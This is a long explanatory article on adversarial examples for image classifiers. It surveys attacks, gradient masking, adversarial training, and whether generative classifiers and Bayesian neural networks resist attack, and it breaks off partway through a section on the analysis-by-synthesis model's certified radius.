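# Generative and Bayesian classifiers as defences against adversarial examples

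## Adversarial examples, generative classifiers and Bayesian neural networks

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label, such as "frog" or "7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions with numerical settings, called weights, learned from labelled images. A network can classify almost every ordinary test image correctly and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to mislead it. An image altered this way without changing its true class is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found a barely visible change that caused misclassification for every network and every image they tried.

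These changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on entirely different images, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

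Most proposed defences keep a standard neural network and change its training or clean up its input. Two other proposals use a different kind of classifier. A generative classifier models how images of each class are generated and picks the class that best explains the input image. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Researchers have claimed that both resist adversarial examples without being trained on them.

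### Measuring the size of a change

Whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example depends on how large a change the attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three measures in wide use, all of them distances between the original image and the altered one, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
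- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every pixel may move by up to this amount.

Two small datasets dominate this literature. MNIST holds grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. The usual L-infinity limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit can be larger because, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read a digit after large changes to its grey values. Above 0.5 the test becomes meaningless, because the attacker can turn every image into the same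 uniform grey.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one up to a stated limit. Some papers instead report the median adversarial distance, the size of change at which half the test images have failed. Both figures depend on the attack used. A better attack might succeed where the one tested failed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. A mathematical proof can instead guarantee that no change below a certain size, called the certified radius, will alter the prediction. This radius tends to be small for large networks.

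None of the three distances matches human perception exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small human study in which about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked within the usual perturbation limit no longer fit their original label. A classifier marked wrong on such an image may agree with people, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target.

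### The attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss (its error score on the true label). The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise with a small change. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

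The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the method's success to the number of pixels. If a network's output responds roughly linearly to its input, with an average weight of size m on each of n pixels, then the method's step shifts the output by about εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with n. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

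Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, and after each step it moves the image back within the limit if necessary. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the image is misclassified, and searches for the weighting between the two that gives the closest adversarial example.

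Other attacks don't need the target classifier's gradient. The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs only the label that the classifier returns. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often pure noise, and walks at random towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. Measured by median squared L2 distance, the changes it found were slightly smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10 and somewhat larger on MNIST. A transfer attack creates adversarial images using a substitute model, then applies them to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent images to a commercial classifier whose workings they could not see, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute. The commercial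 classifier got 84% of the resulting images wrong.

Some classifiers use random numbers at test time, so the same image gives a slightly different output on each run. This makes the gradient from a single run unreliable for an attacker. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker draws the random numbers many times and follows the average gradient. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to handle randomness in the outside world, with the aim of making images that still fool a classifier after a change of angle or viewpoint.

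### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The strongest attacks follow gradients, so a classifier can look robust merely because its gradients are useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking and gave the example of defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation flattens the gradients around the training images, so FGSM mostly failed when applied directly to the distilled network. But adversarial examples made on an undistilled substitute readily fooled it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks directly with a better-chosen loss and succeeded on every image, whereas earlier attacks had succeeded on 0.5%.

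Other defences failed as distillation had. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven used operations with no usable derivative or with numerical instabilities, some added randomness, and some ran a network repeatedly in a loop, which made the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. Generative classifiers and Bayesian neural networks can naturally have any of these properties, even when their designers do not intend to hide anything from an attacker.

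Athalye and colleagues also gave warning signs to look for in a paper's results. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attack without access to the model should not beat one with full access. Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. An attack's success rate should rise with the size of the permitted change and reach 100% when there is no limit.

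A stock attack that fails therefore proves little about an unusual model. Such a model needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence after studying how it works. Adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong, however. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, including a generative classifier, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but a common mistake was to reuse one that had broken an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. No number of failed attacks can establish that a model is robust, although one successful attack can refute the claim.

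### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence with the best record is also the most direct one. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

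Here θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, for which they used PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produced. Their networks had 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at the 0.3 limit and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 figure has risen a good deal since. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of that leaderboard, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images. The 98 defended models it counted in this category were less accurate on unaltered images than undefended ones, averaging about 12 percentage points below the best undefended model and about 7.6 points below undefended networks of the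 same or a similar design.

Adversarial training has another weakness, which matters more for the defences discussed here, because it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that a network trained only on L-infinity attacks gains limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Someone must also choose the attack in advance. A classifier that was robust because of what it had learned about images would avoid both problems, which is much of the appeal of the generative and Bayesian proposals. Its results would still need to compare well with those of adversarially trained networks, and a good AutoAttack score alone would not establish its robustness, since AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that is not adapted to the defence being tested.

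### Modelling labels or modelling images

An ordinary network is a discriminative classifier. It learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, directly from labelled examples. It is trained only to separate the classes, so it does not have to model what a typical image looks like.

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood. This is the probability density that the model gives to image x on the assumption that it belongs to class y. To label an image, the classifier computes this density for every class and applies Bayes' rule:

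p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. Since p(x) is the same for every label, only the differences between classes affect the choice. With two equally common classes and natural log-likelihoods of −100 and −103, the first class gets a probability of about 95%. The result would be the same at −1,000 and −1,003. The absolute level measures how well the image fits the model. It is the basis of the off-manifold conjecture, which holds that adversarial examples lie away from real data and that a good density model would give them a low likelihood.

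The hard part is a good model of p(x|y). The oldest generative classifier, naive Bayes, treats every pixel as independent of the others once the class is known, which is plainly false for images. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced it with deep latent-variable models. A latent variable z is a short list of numbers that nobody observes and that stands for whatever makes one image of a class differ from another, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. The model draws z from a simple distribution, and a neural network, the decoder, turns z into an image. The likelihood of an image then adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

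p(x|y) = ∫ p(x|z, y) p(z|y) dz

No one can compute this integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network. The usual way out is to bring in a second distribution q(z), which concentrates on the values of z that could plausibly have produced x. Dividing and multiplying by q turns the integral into an average over draws from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

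log p(x|y) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z, y) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z|y) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well from z. The second subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the prior over z, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they become more different. The decoder and q can be trained together by maximizing the ELBO. When a second network, the encoder, produces q from the image, the model is called a variational autoencoder. The 2018 analysis-by-synthesis model uses one for each digit.

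The ELBO is lower than the log-likelihood by the divergence between q and the exact distribution of z given the image and the class. This gap can differ between classes, so comparing ELBOs is not quite the same as comparing likelihoods. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing ten samples of z per class and weighting them to estimate the likelihood. The sampling adds randomness at test time, which an attacker has to average out.

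### Distributions over weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps track of them. It starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that were plausible beforehand and also explain the labels:

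p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

The network's output for a new image is the posterior predictive, the average of the predictions that the different weights would make:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

In practice this is an average over a finite number of draws of θ. The draws can also be used to measure uncertainty. If each draw gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, the training data were not enough to determine the answer, and the classifier can decline to give one. Researchers initially hoped to detect adversarial examples this way.

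The exact posterior of a neural network cannot be computed in practice, and approximations to it differ considerably in quality. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high, and records the position at intervals. Given enough time, its samples follow the true posterior, which makes it the reference method, but in practice it works only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. It scales to large networks, but even the closest member may be a poor approximation. Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Standard dropout switches off random units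 of the network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time and averages the outputs of several runs, treating each run as a draw from a rough approximation to the posterior.

The attacker's target is the averaged prediction, whichever method supplies the draws. An attack on a single draw can fail because the other draws give different predictions. Feng and colleagues note that the attacker should average the predictions before taking the gradient of the loss, because averaging the gradients of the separate losses gives a weaker attack under the usual loss functions.

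### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

The word "Bayesian" thus covers two separate ideas in this literature. One is the use of Bayes' rule to get from p(x|y) to a label. The other is a probability distribution over the weights. A model can have either without the other:

| | One fixed setting of the weights | A distribution over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learns p(y\|x) | Ordinary neural network | The usual Bayesian neural network |
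| Learns p(x\|y) | Analysis by synthesis; the models of Li and colleagues | Possible, but not the usual form of either defence |

Generative classifiers are easily confused with Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), partly because of their names. Li and colleagues call their generative classifiers "deep Bayes", although the weights are fixed after training, and compare them with discriminative classifiers that include a BNN built with dropout. Variational inference for a BNN also maximises an ELBO, as training a variational autoencoder does. In the BNN, the unknown quantity is θ, which is shared by the whole training set, and the bound is on the probability of the training labels. In the variational autoencoder, the unknown is z, which is different for every image, and the bound is on the density of the image itself. A standard BNN does not model images, so evidence that generative classifiers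 resist attack is not evidence about BNNs, or vice versa.

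## Why a perfect model of the data might resist attack, and when it would not

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, but almost every setting of those values is noise, and real digits differ from one another in far fewer than 784 ways. Researchers therefore picture the real images as lying on a manifold, a thin curved region inside the space of all possible images. The off-manifold conjecture uses this picture to explain why a generative classifier should resist attack. The argument has four steps:

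1. The images of each class lie on or near a manifold.
2. Adversarial examples lie off it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an adversarial change is not a meaningful one, so it must push the image away from the real data.
3. A good density model gives a low density to anything off the manifold.
4. The classifier therefore rejects an adversarial example, or is unsure about it, instead of giving it a confident wrong label.

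Li and colleagues give the example of an altered photograph of a cat that a generative classifier labels "dog". If the density model is perfect, p(x, "dog") will be far below its usual level unless the picture is truly ambiguous, so a threshold on the density would detect the attack.

Later work has challenged every step except the first. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, found adversarial examples on the manifold itself. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that an attacker can fool even a near-optimal density model without being detected. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, showed that a classifier that uses the exact densities can still change its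 label after a tiny change to the image.

For ordinary networks, the evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that two-layer networks are more vulnerable to off-manifold changes when images have many more pixels than real directions of variation, even though accuracy on real data doesn't suffer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has a dimension orders of magnitude higher than the set of natural images people would put there. That leaves much room for off-manifold errors. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used generative models to make roughly on-manifold changes,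 which fooled networks more often than off-manifold changes did.

Even if the conjecture is right about real images, a working classifier depends on three further conditions, which can fail independently. The ideal classifier, which uses the true densities, has to be robust. A model learned from a finite dataset has to come close enough to the ideal one. The approximation used at test time, such as an ELBO or a few draws of the weights, has to preserve that robustness.

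### When the ideal classifier is robust

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label under the true densities, and no other classifier makes fewer mistakes on unaltered data. A generative classifier with perfect density models would be Bayes-optimal.

A small example shows how it can be vulnerable. Suppose that two equally common classes, A and B, differ only in one feature t, such as the brightness of a patch of the image. In class A, t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_A. In class B it has mean 1 and standard deviation σ_B. Everything else about the images is independent of t and has the same distribution in both classes, so it cancels when the classifier compares densities. The boundary lies where the two densities are equal:

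t²/σ_A² − (t − 1)²/σ_B² = 2 log(σ_B/σ_A)

If the standard deviations are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the boundary is halfway between the means. If they differ, the boundary moves towards the narrower class:

| σ_A | σ_B | Change that turns a typical A into a "B" | Accuracy on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 99.95% |

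The point t = 0.04 shows why this happens when σ_A is 0.01 and σ_B is 0.5. It is four standard deviations from A's mean, so it almost never occurs in A. It is unusual in B too, but the density there is about nine times as high, so the classifier correctly rates B as more likely. Rejecting inputs with such low density would not help much, because it would also reject the roughly 5% of genuine B inputs that lie at least as far from B's mean. Making A narrower still, as in the last row, makes the classifier more accurate but easier to attack.

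Richardson and Weiss proved that the same thing happens with mixtures of many Gaussians in many dimensions. In their symmetric case, each class consists of several flat, low-dimensional sheets, blurred by the same small amount of noise in both classes. As the noise shrinks, the optimal rule becomes to choose the class with the nearest sheet. An image lies almost on its own sheet and at least some distance d from the other class's sheets. A change of length δ can alter each distance by at most δ, so the label cannot flip until the change reaches d/2, regardless of the number of pixels.

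In Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric case, one class varies far less than the other in some direction. As the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger goes to zero, the optimal boundary approaches nearly every image of the narrower class. The same problem can arise with non-Gaussian classes. If a feature almost always takes one value in the first class, and every combination of values has some probability in the second, changing that feature by a single level is enough to change the optimal label. Richardson and Weiss concluded that even a classifier built on the true generative model can be arbitrarily vulnerable.

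One could object that these altered inputs belong to B, since the true densities favour B. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) takes a similar view. It assumes that the data have definite correct labels, and concludes that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole domain, but can have them if the data leave gaps. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help a user whose classifier gives a different answer after a change to the input that no one can see.

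Optimising for robustness instead of accuracy would not necessarily lead to a very different boundary either. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that the best classifier under attack stays close to the Bayes-optimal one, and that the permitted perturbation size controls the gap. The proof assumes that the Bayes-optimal boundary is regular and that the densities are non-degenerate, which makes the Bayes-optimal classifier unique and stable. It does not guarantee that the data lie far from this boundary.

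### What learned classifiers did with the same data

Richardson and Weiss also tested whether ordinary training finds a robust boundary when one exists. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to photographs of celebrities, split by attributes such as smiling, and to pairs of MNIST digits. They then adjusted the mixtures and drew synthetic images from them, so they knew the exact densities and could compute the optimal classifier.

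In the symmetric datasets, every Gaussian had the same small noise. The asymmetric datasets had an additional, much noisier Gaussian in each class, which reduced the average L2 change needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling faces and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6.

They then trained three discriminative classifiers on the symmetric images. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard design for images. The other two were support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A linear SVM can only draw a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM can draw a curved one based on distances to training images. The average L2 changes needed to fool each classifier were:

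| Symmetric dataset | Optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |

The CNN classified all the unaltered test images in these three datasets correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal its vulnerability. Larger CNNs were vulnerable too. A form of adversarial training produced a robust CNN at only one of the settings tried, and that CNN was considerably less accurate. A robust and accurate classifier was clearly possible for these datasets, but the CNN's training did not produce one.

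The ranking of the three learned classifiers was the same on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the CNN on the CIFAR-10 pairs. The only generative classifier in the experiments was the true model. Richardson and Weiss did not train one on the synthetic images, so the results don't show whether a learned generative classifier would have come closer to the optimum than the CNN did.

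### Errors on the data manifold

Gilmer and colleagues chose a task with an obviously robust solution. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each point is labelled by the sphere it is on. A classifier that thresholds the distance from the centre at 1.15 makes no errors, and moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot change its predicted label.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the point keeps its true label and true density. This "manifold attack" still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

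The explanation is geometric. Suppose that a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement of errors that keeps them farthest from the other points, on average, is a single cap around one pole. But in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only about 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, and even a small cap must reach almost that far. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

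Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this comes to about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000. Networks of three designs all came close to this limit, so on this dataset the only way to become much more robust is to make far fewer ordinary errors.

This disproves the idea that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about generative classifiers. The ideal classifier is robust, so the fault was in learning. A simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect solution from unlimited data, but when trained on a million points it still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of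 data. Fetaya and colleagues also pointed out that an attack can lower the density the model assigns to a point without changing the true density. If the model gives the attacked point a low density under every class, a density threshold will still catch it.

### How much robustness images allow

Real images don't necessarily behave like the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. A CNN with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was much more vulnerable than its error rate required.

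Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, calculated a limit for more realistic data. They defined intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach, given that it gets at least a fraction α of unaltered images wrong. They assumed that a generator produces the images of each class by turning a latent Gaussian vector z into an image, and that moving z by a small distance r changes the image by at most L·r. The argument then runs as follows:

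- The classifier's errors occupy a region of the latent space with probability at least α.
- An attacker who may change the image by ε can move z by at least ε/L.
- By a theorem about Gaussian distributions, the points within ε/L of the error region have a total probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

In the simplest case, where the error rate is at least α in every class, robust accuracy can't exceed one minus this quantity, apart from a small allowance for places where the bound L fails. If α is 5% and ε/L is 1, the limit is about 75%.

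They estimated L for two trained image generators, one for MNIST digits and one for ten kinds of colour photograph. The limits turned out to be far above what networks trained for robustness achieved on the same generated images:

| Generated images | L2 limit on the change | Bound on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten photograph classes | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
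| Ten photograph classes | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling, which tends to underestimate it. A larger L would raise the bounds, so this error does not explain the gap. However, a high upper bound does not prove that a classifier can reach it, and the calculation does not limit classifiers with an error rate below α.

They also attacked the trained networks using only images that the generator could produce. The networks resisted these on-manifold attacks much better than unrestricted ones, with robust accuracies closer to the bound. This result fits the off-manifold conjecture but conflicts with the 2022 finding that on-manifold changes succeed more often. However, searching through a generator is harder than changing pixels directly, so the on-manifold attacks may have missed some errors.

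### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what a classifier would need in order to have no adversarial examples either on or off the manifold. They worked with Bayesian neural networks rather than generative classifiers, and counted an input as adversarial only if the network gives it a confident wrong label or is confident about an input far from all the data. An unsure answer counts as a success. They require two things:

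- **Invariance.** If a transformation of an image does not change its true label, it must not change the network's prediction. For the spheres, this means that rotating a point makes no difference.
- **Uncertainty away from the data.** The different draws of the weights must disagree enough, everywhere outside small balls around the training points, to make the averaged prediction unsure. Gal and Smith measure the disagreement by the mutual information between the weights and the label, which is how much one would learn about the weights from seeing the true label.

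The proof enlarges the training set with every permitted transformation of every training point. If the transformations are rotations, one training point per sphere is enough to cover both spheres. Each network in the average must fit all these points perfectly, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Since the averaged prediction changes continuously, it stays confident and correct within some ball around each point. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so its probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε, and the prediction is not confident. Every confident prediction is therefore inside a ball, where it is correct.

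The result is weaker than it sounds, because the second condition assumes most of what a defender would want to prove. Gal and Smith acknowledged that they had not shown such a network exists. The proof also gives no minimum size for the balls, so an attacker might be able to make the network unsure with a tiny change, which would count as a failure in the usual measure of robust accuracy. The proof does not deal with attack gradients, unlike the later argument that they cancel out in a BNN when there is enough data.

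The spheres example shows what each condition contributes. An ordinary network with rotation invariance built in has no adversarial examples on the spheres, but might still be confident far from them. A BNN without the invariance is never confidently wrong, but is unsure about almost every point it was not trained on. Only a BNN with the invariance recognises all valid points and rejects the rest.

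For images, nobody can list all the transformations that leave the label unchanged, and a real CNN is certainly not invariant to all of them. Gal and Smith argued that a CNN's high test accuracy shows that its invariances are good enough in practice. They considered the uncertainty condition harder to meet, and tested it on synthetic digits from a variational autoencoder with two latent variables, whose density they could calculate. As an attack on an ordinary network proceeded, the density of the images fell, in line with the off-manifold conjecture. A BNN sampled with HMC, the reference method, had high uncertainty where the density was low.

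The HMC network also resisted a gradient attack much better than an ordinary network did. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the attack succeeded on 14% of images against the HMC network, hardly more than the 10% for random noise of the same size. Against the ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 52% and the noise on 3%. With changes of up to 0.2, the attack succeeded on 32% of images against the HMC network and 97% against the ordinary one. But the attacker used a single new draw of the weights for each gradient instead of averaging over many, so a better attack might have succeeded more often.

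Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation than HMC, did not meet the uncertainty condition. Gal and Smith found "holes", places far from the training data where the dropout network was confident and the HMC network was not. They searched for them on a grid in the latent space, without gradients, and produced meaningless images that the dropout network classified with more than 90% confidence. Averaging several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes, but with changes limited to 0.175 per pixel, the gradient attack still succeeded on 79% of images, compared with 91% for a single dropout network.

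## How the analysis-by-synthesis classifier works

Even if the ideal classifier is robust, a working version can lose that robustness if it approximates the densities badly at test time. *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced ABS, a classifier for MNIST digits designed with particular attention to this step. For each of the ten digits, ABS generates the closest imitation of the input that it can find, then picks the digit with the best imitation. The idea came from the visual cortex, which has many connections running backwards from one visual area to another. Schott and colleagues suggested that this feedback works as a check. If someone mistakes a slightly altered image of a cat for a bus, trying to picture the bus would reveal that the image has no bus features.

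The published paper, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, describes a revised model. This model comes in two versions, ABS and Binary ABS, which use the same trained networks.

### From one image to ten scores

The analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) classifier contains ten variational autoencoders, each trained only on images of one handwritten digit. Each has a four-layer decoder that turns a latent variable z, made up of eight numbers, into a 28 by 28 image, G(z). The decoder for 7 can generate sevens with many slants and thicknesses, but it was not trained on 9s and should generate them badly.

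For each class c, the model looks for the z that gives the highest value of

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − KL(z) ] + C

The first term measures the L2 distance between the drawn image and the input. Here σ is the standard deviation of the pixel noise the model assumes around every drawing. KL(z) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a Gaussian of fixed width centred on z and the prior over z. It is smallest at z = 0 and grows by half the squared length of z, so it penalises unusual ways of writing a digit. The constant C is the same for every class.

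This score is the ELBO, except that ABS uses only the centre of q instead of averaging over samples from it. This removes one source of randomness, but the score can then exceed the log-likelihood.

The expression in brackets can have many local maxima, so ABS starts with a random search. For each class, it decodes 8,000 random values of z, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. Across the ten digit classes, classifying one image takes 80,000 comparisons with decoded images and 500 gradient steps, while an ordinary network needs one forward pass.

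### Why the encoder is dropped

A variational autoencoder's encoder can find z much faster. ABS uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is a neural network applied directly to the input, and an attacker can fool it like any other. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes such attacks on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers. The attacker alters an image until its reconstruction is essentially the same as that of a different target image.

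If ABS relied on its encoders, an attacker could slightly alter an image of a 7 so that the encoder for sevens returned a poor z. The decoder would then draw a poor 7, and the score for the true class would drop sharply, even though a search over z could still find a good one.

Dropping the encoder also makes it possible to prove a limit on how much a small change to the input can alter the score. For any fixed z, the drawing G(z) does not depend on the input, so a change of length ε to the input changes its distance from the drawing by at most ε. The input affects the score only through these distances. With an encoder, this argument would fail, because a tiny change to the input could change z by a large amount.

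However, the result of the search is not a differentiable function of the input, so an attacker cannot use the usual gradient. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, and they designed an attack specifically for it.

### Turning scores into a confidence

The class with the highest score is the predicted label. To get probabilities, ABS uses a modified softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

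p(y|x) = ( exp(α ℓ_y) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α ℓ_c) + η )

The scale α controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences between scores. In an ordinary softmax, where the offset η is zero, only these differences matter, so a meaningless image that fits all ten classes badly can still get nearly 100% confidence for the class it fits best. Adding a positive η works as if every class could also produce any image with the same tiny density. When all ten exponentials are small compared with η, the probabilities approach 10% each.

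Schott and colleagues chose η to give a median confidence of 0.9 on ordinary test images. If the other nine exponentials are negligible, a confidence of 0.9 requires the leading one to be 80 times η. If the leading exponential is only a tenth of η, the confidence falls to 10.9%. The offset therefore makes the confidence depend again on the absolute likelihood, which the off-manifold conjecture relies on. It can't make the label more robust, because adding the same constant to every class leaves their order unchanged.

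### Binary ABS and the effect of rounding

Binary ABS rounds every pixel of the input to 0 or 1 before calculating the scores. It also multiplies each class's score by a learned weight to recover some accuracy. Schott and colleagues found the weights with a search on the training set. All ten lie between 0.96 and 1.06, so they change the prediction only when the top scores are close. In the first version of the paper, a small network calculated a weight from z instead.

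Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. An attacker with the usual L-infinity limit of 0.3 cannot push a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the threshold of 0.5, so rounding erases any change to these pixels. The attacker can flip only the grey pixels, which are mostly along the edges of strokes.

Rounding pixels to black or white can protect a classifier against L-infinity attacks on MNIST without any generative model. In the first version of their paper, Schott and colleagues added rounding to a standard CNN and tried five L-infinity attacks at the 0.3 limit. The CNN kept 74% accuracy under the most effective attack, whereas two of the attacks reduced the accuracy of the same CNN design to zero when rounding was not used. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept at least 95% under the same attacks. A good L-infinity result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence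 that a classifier has learned what digits look like. Rounding also has no obvious equivalent for colour photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range.

Rounding is less useful against L2 attacks, where the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Flipping a pure black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, which rounding turns into a change of 1, and a pixel with a value of 0.49 flips with almost no change.

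### Deriving the certified radius

The limit on how fast distances can change leads to a certified radius. Suppose that the model labels the unaltered image x correctly as y. Three quantities are needed:

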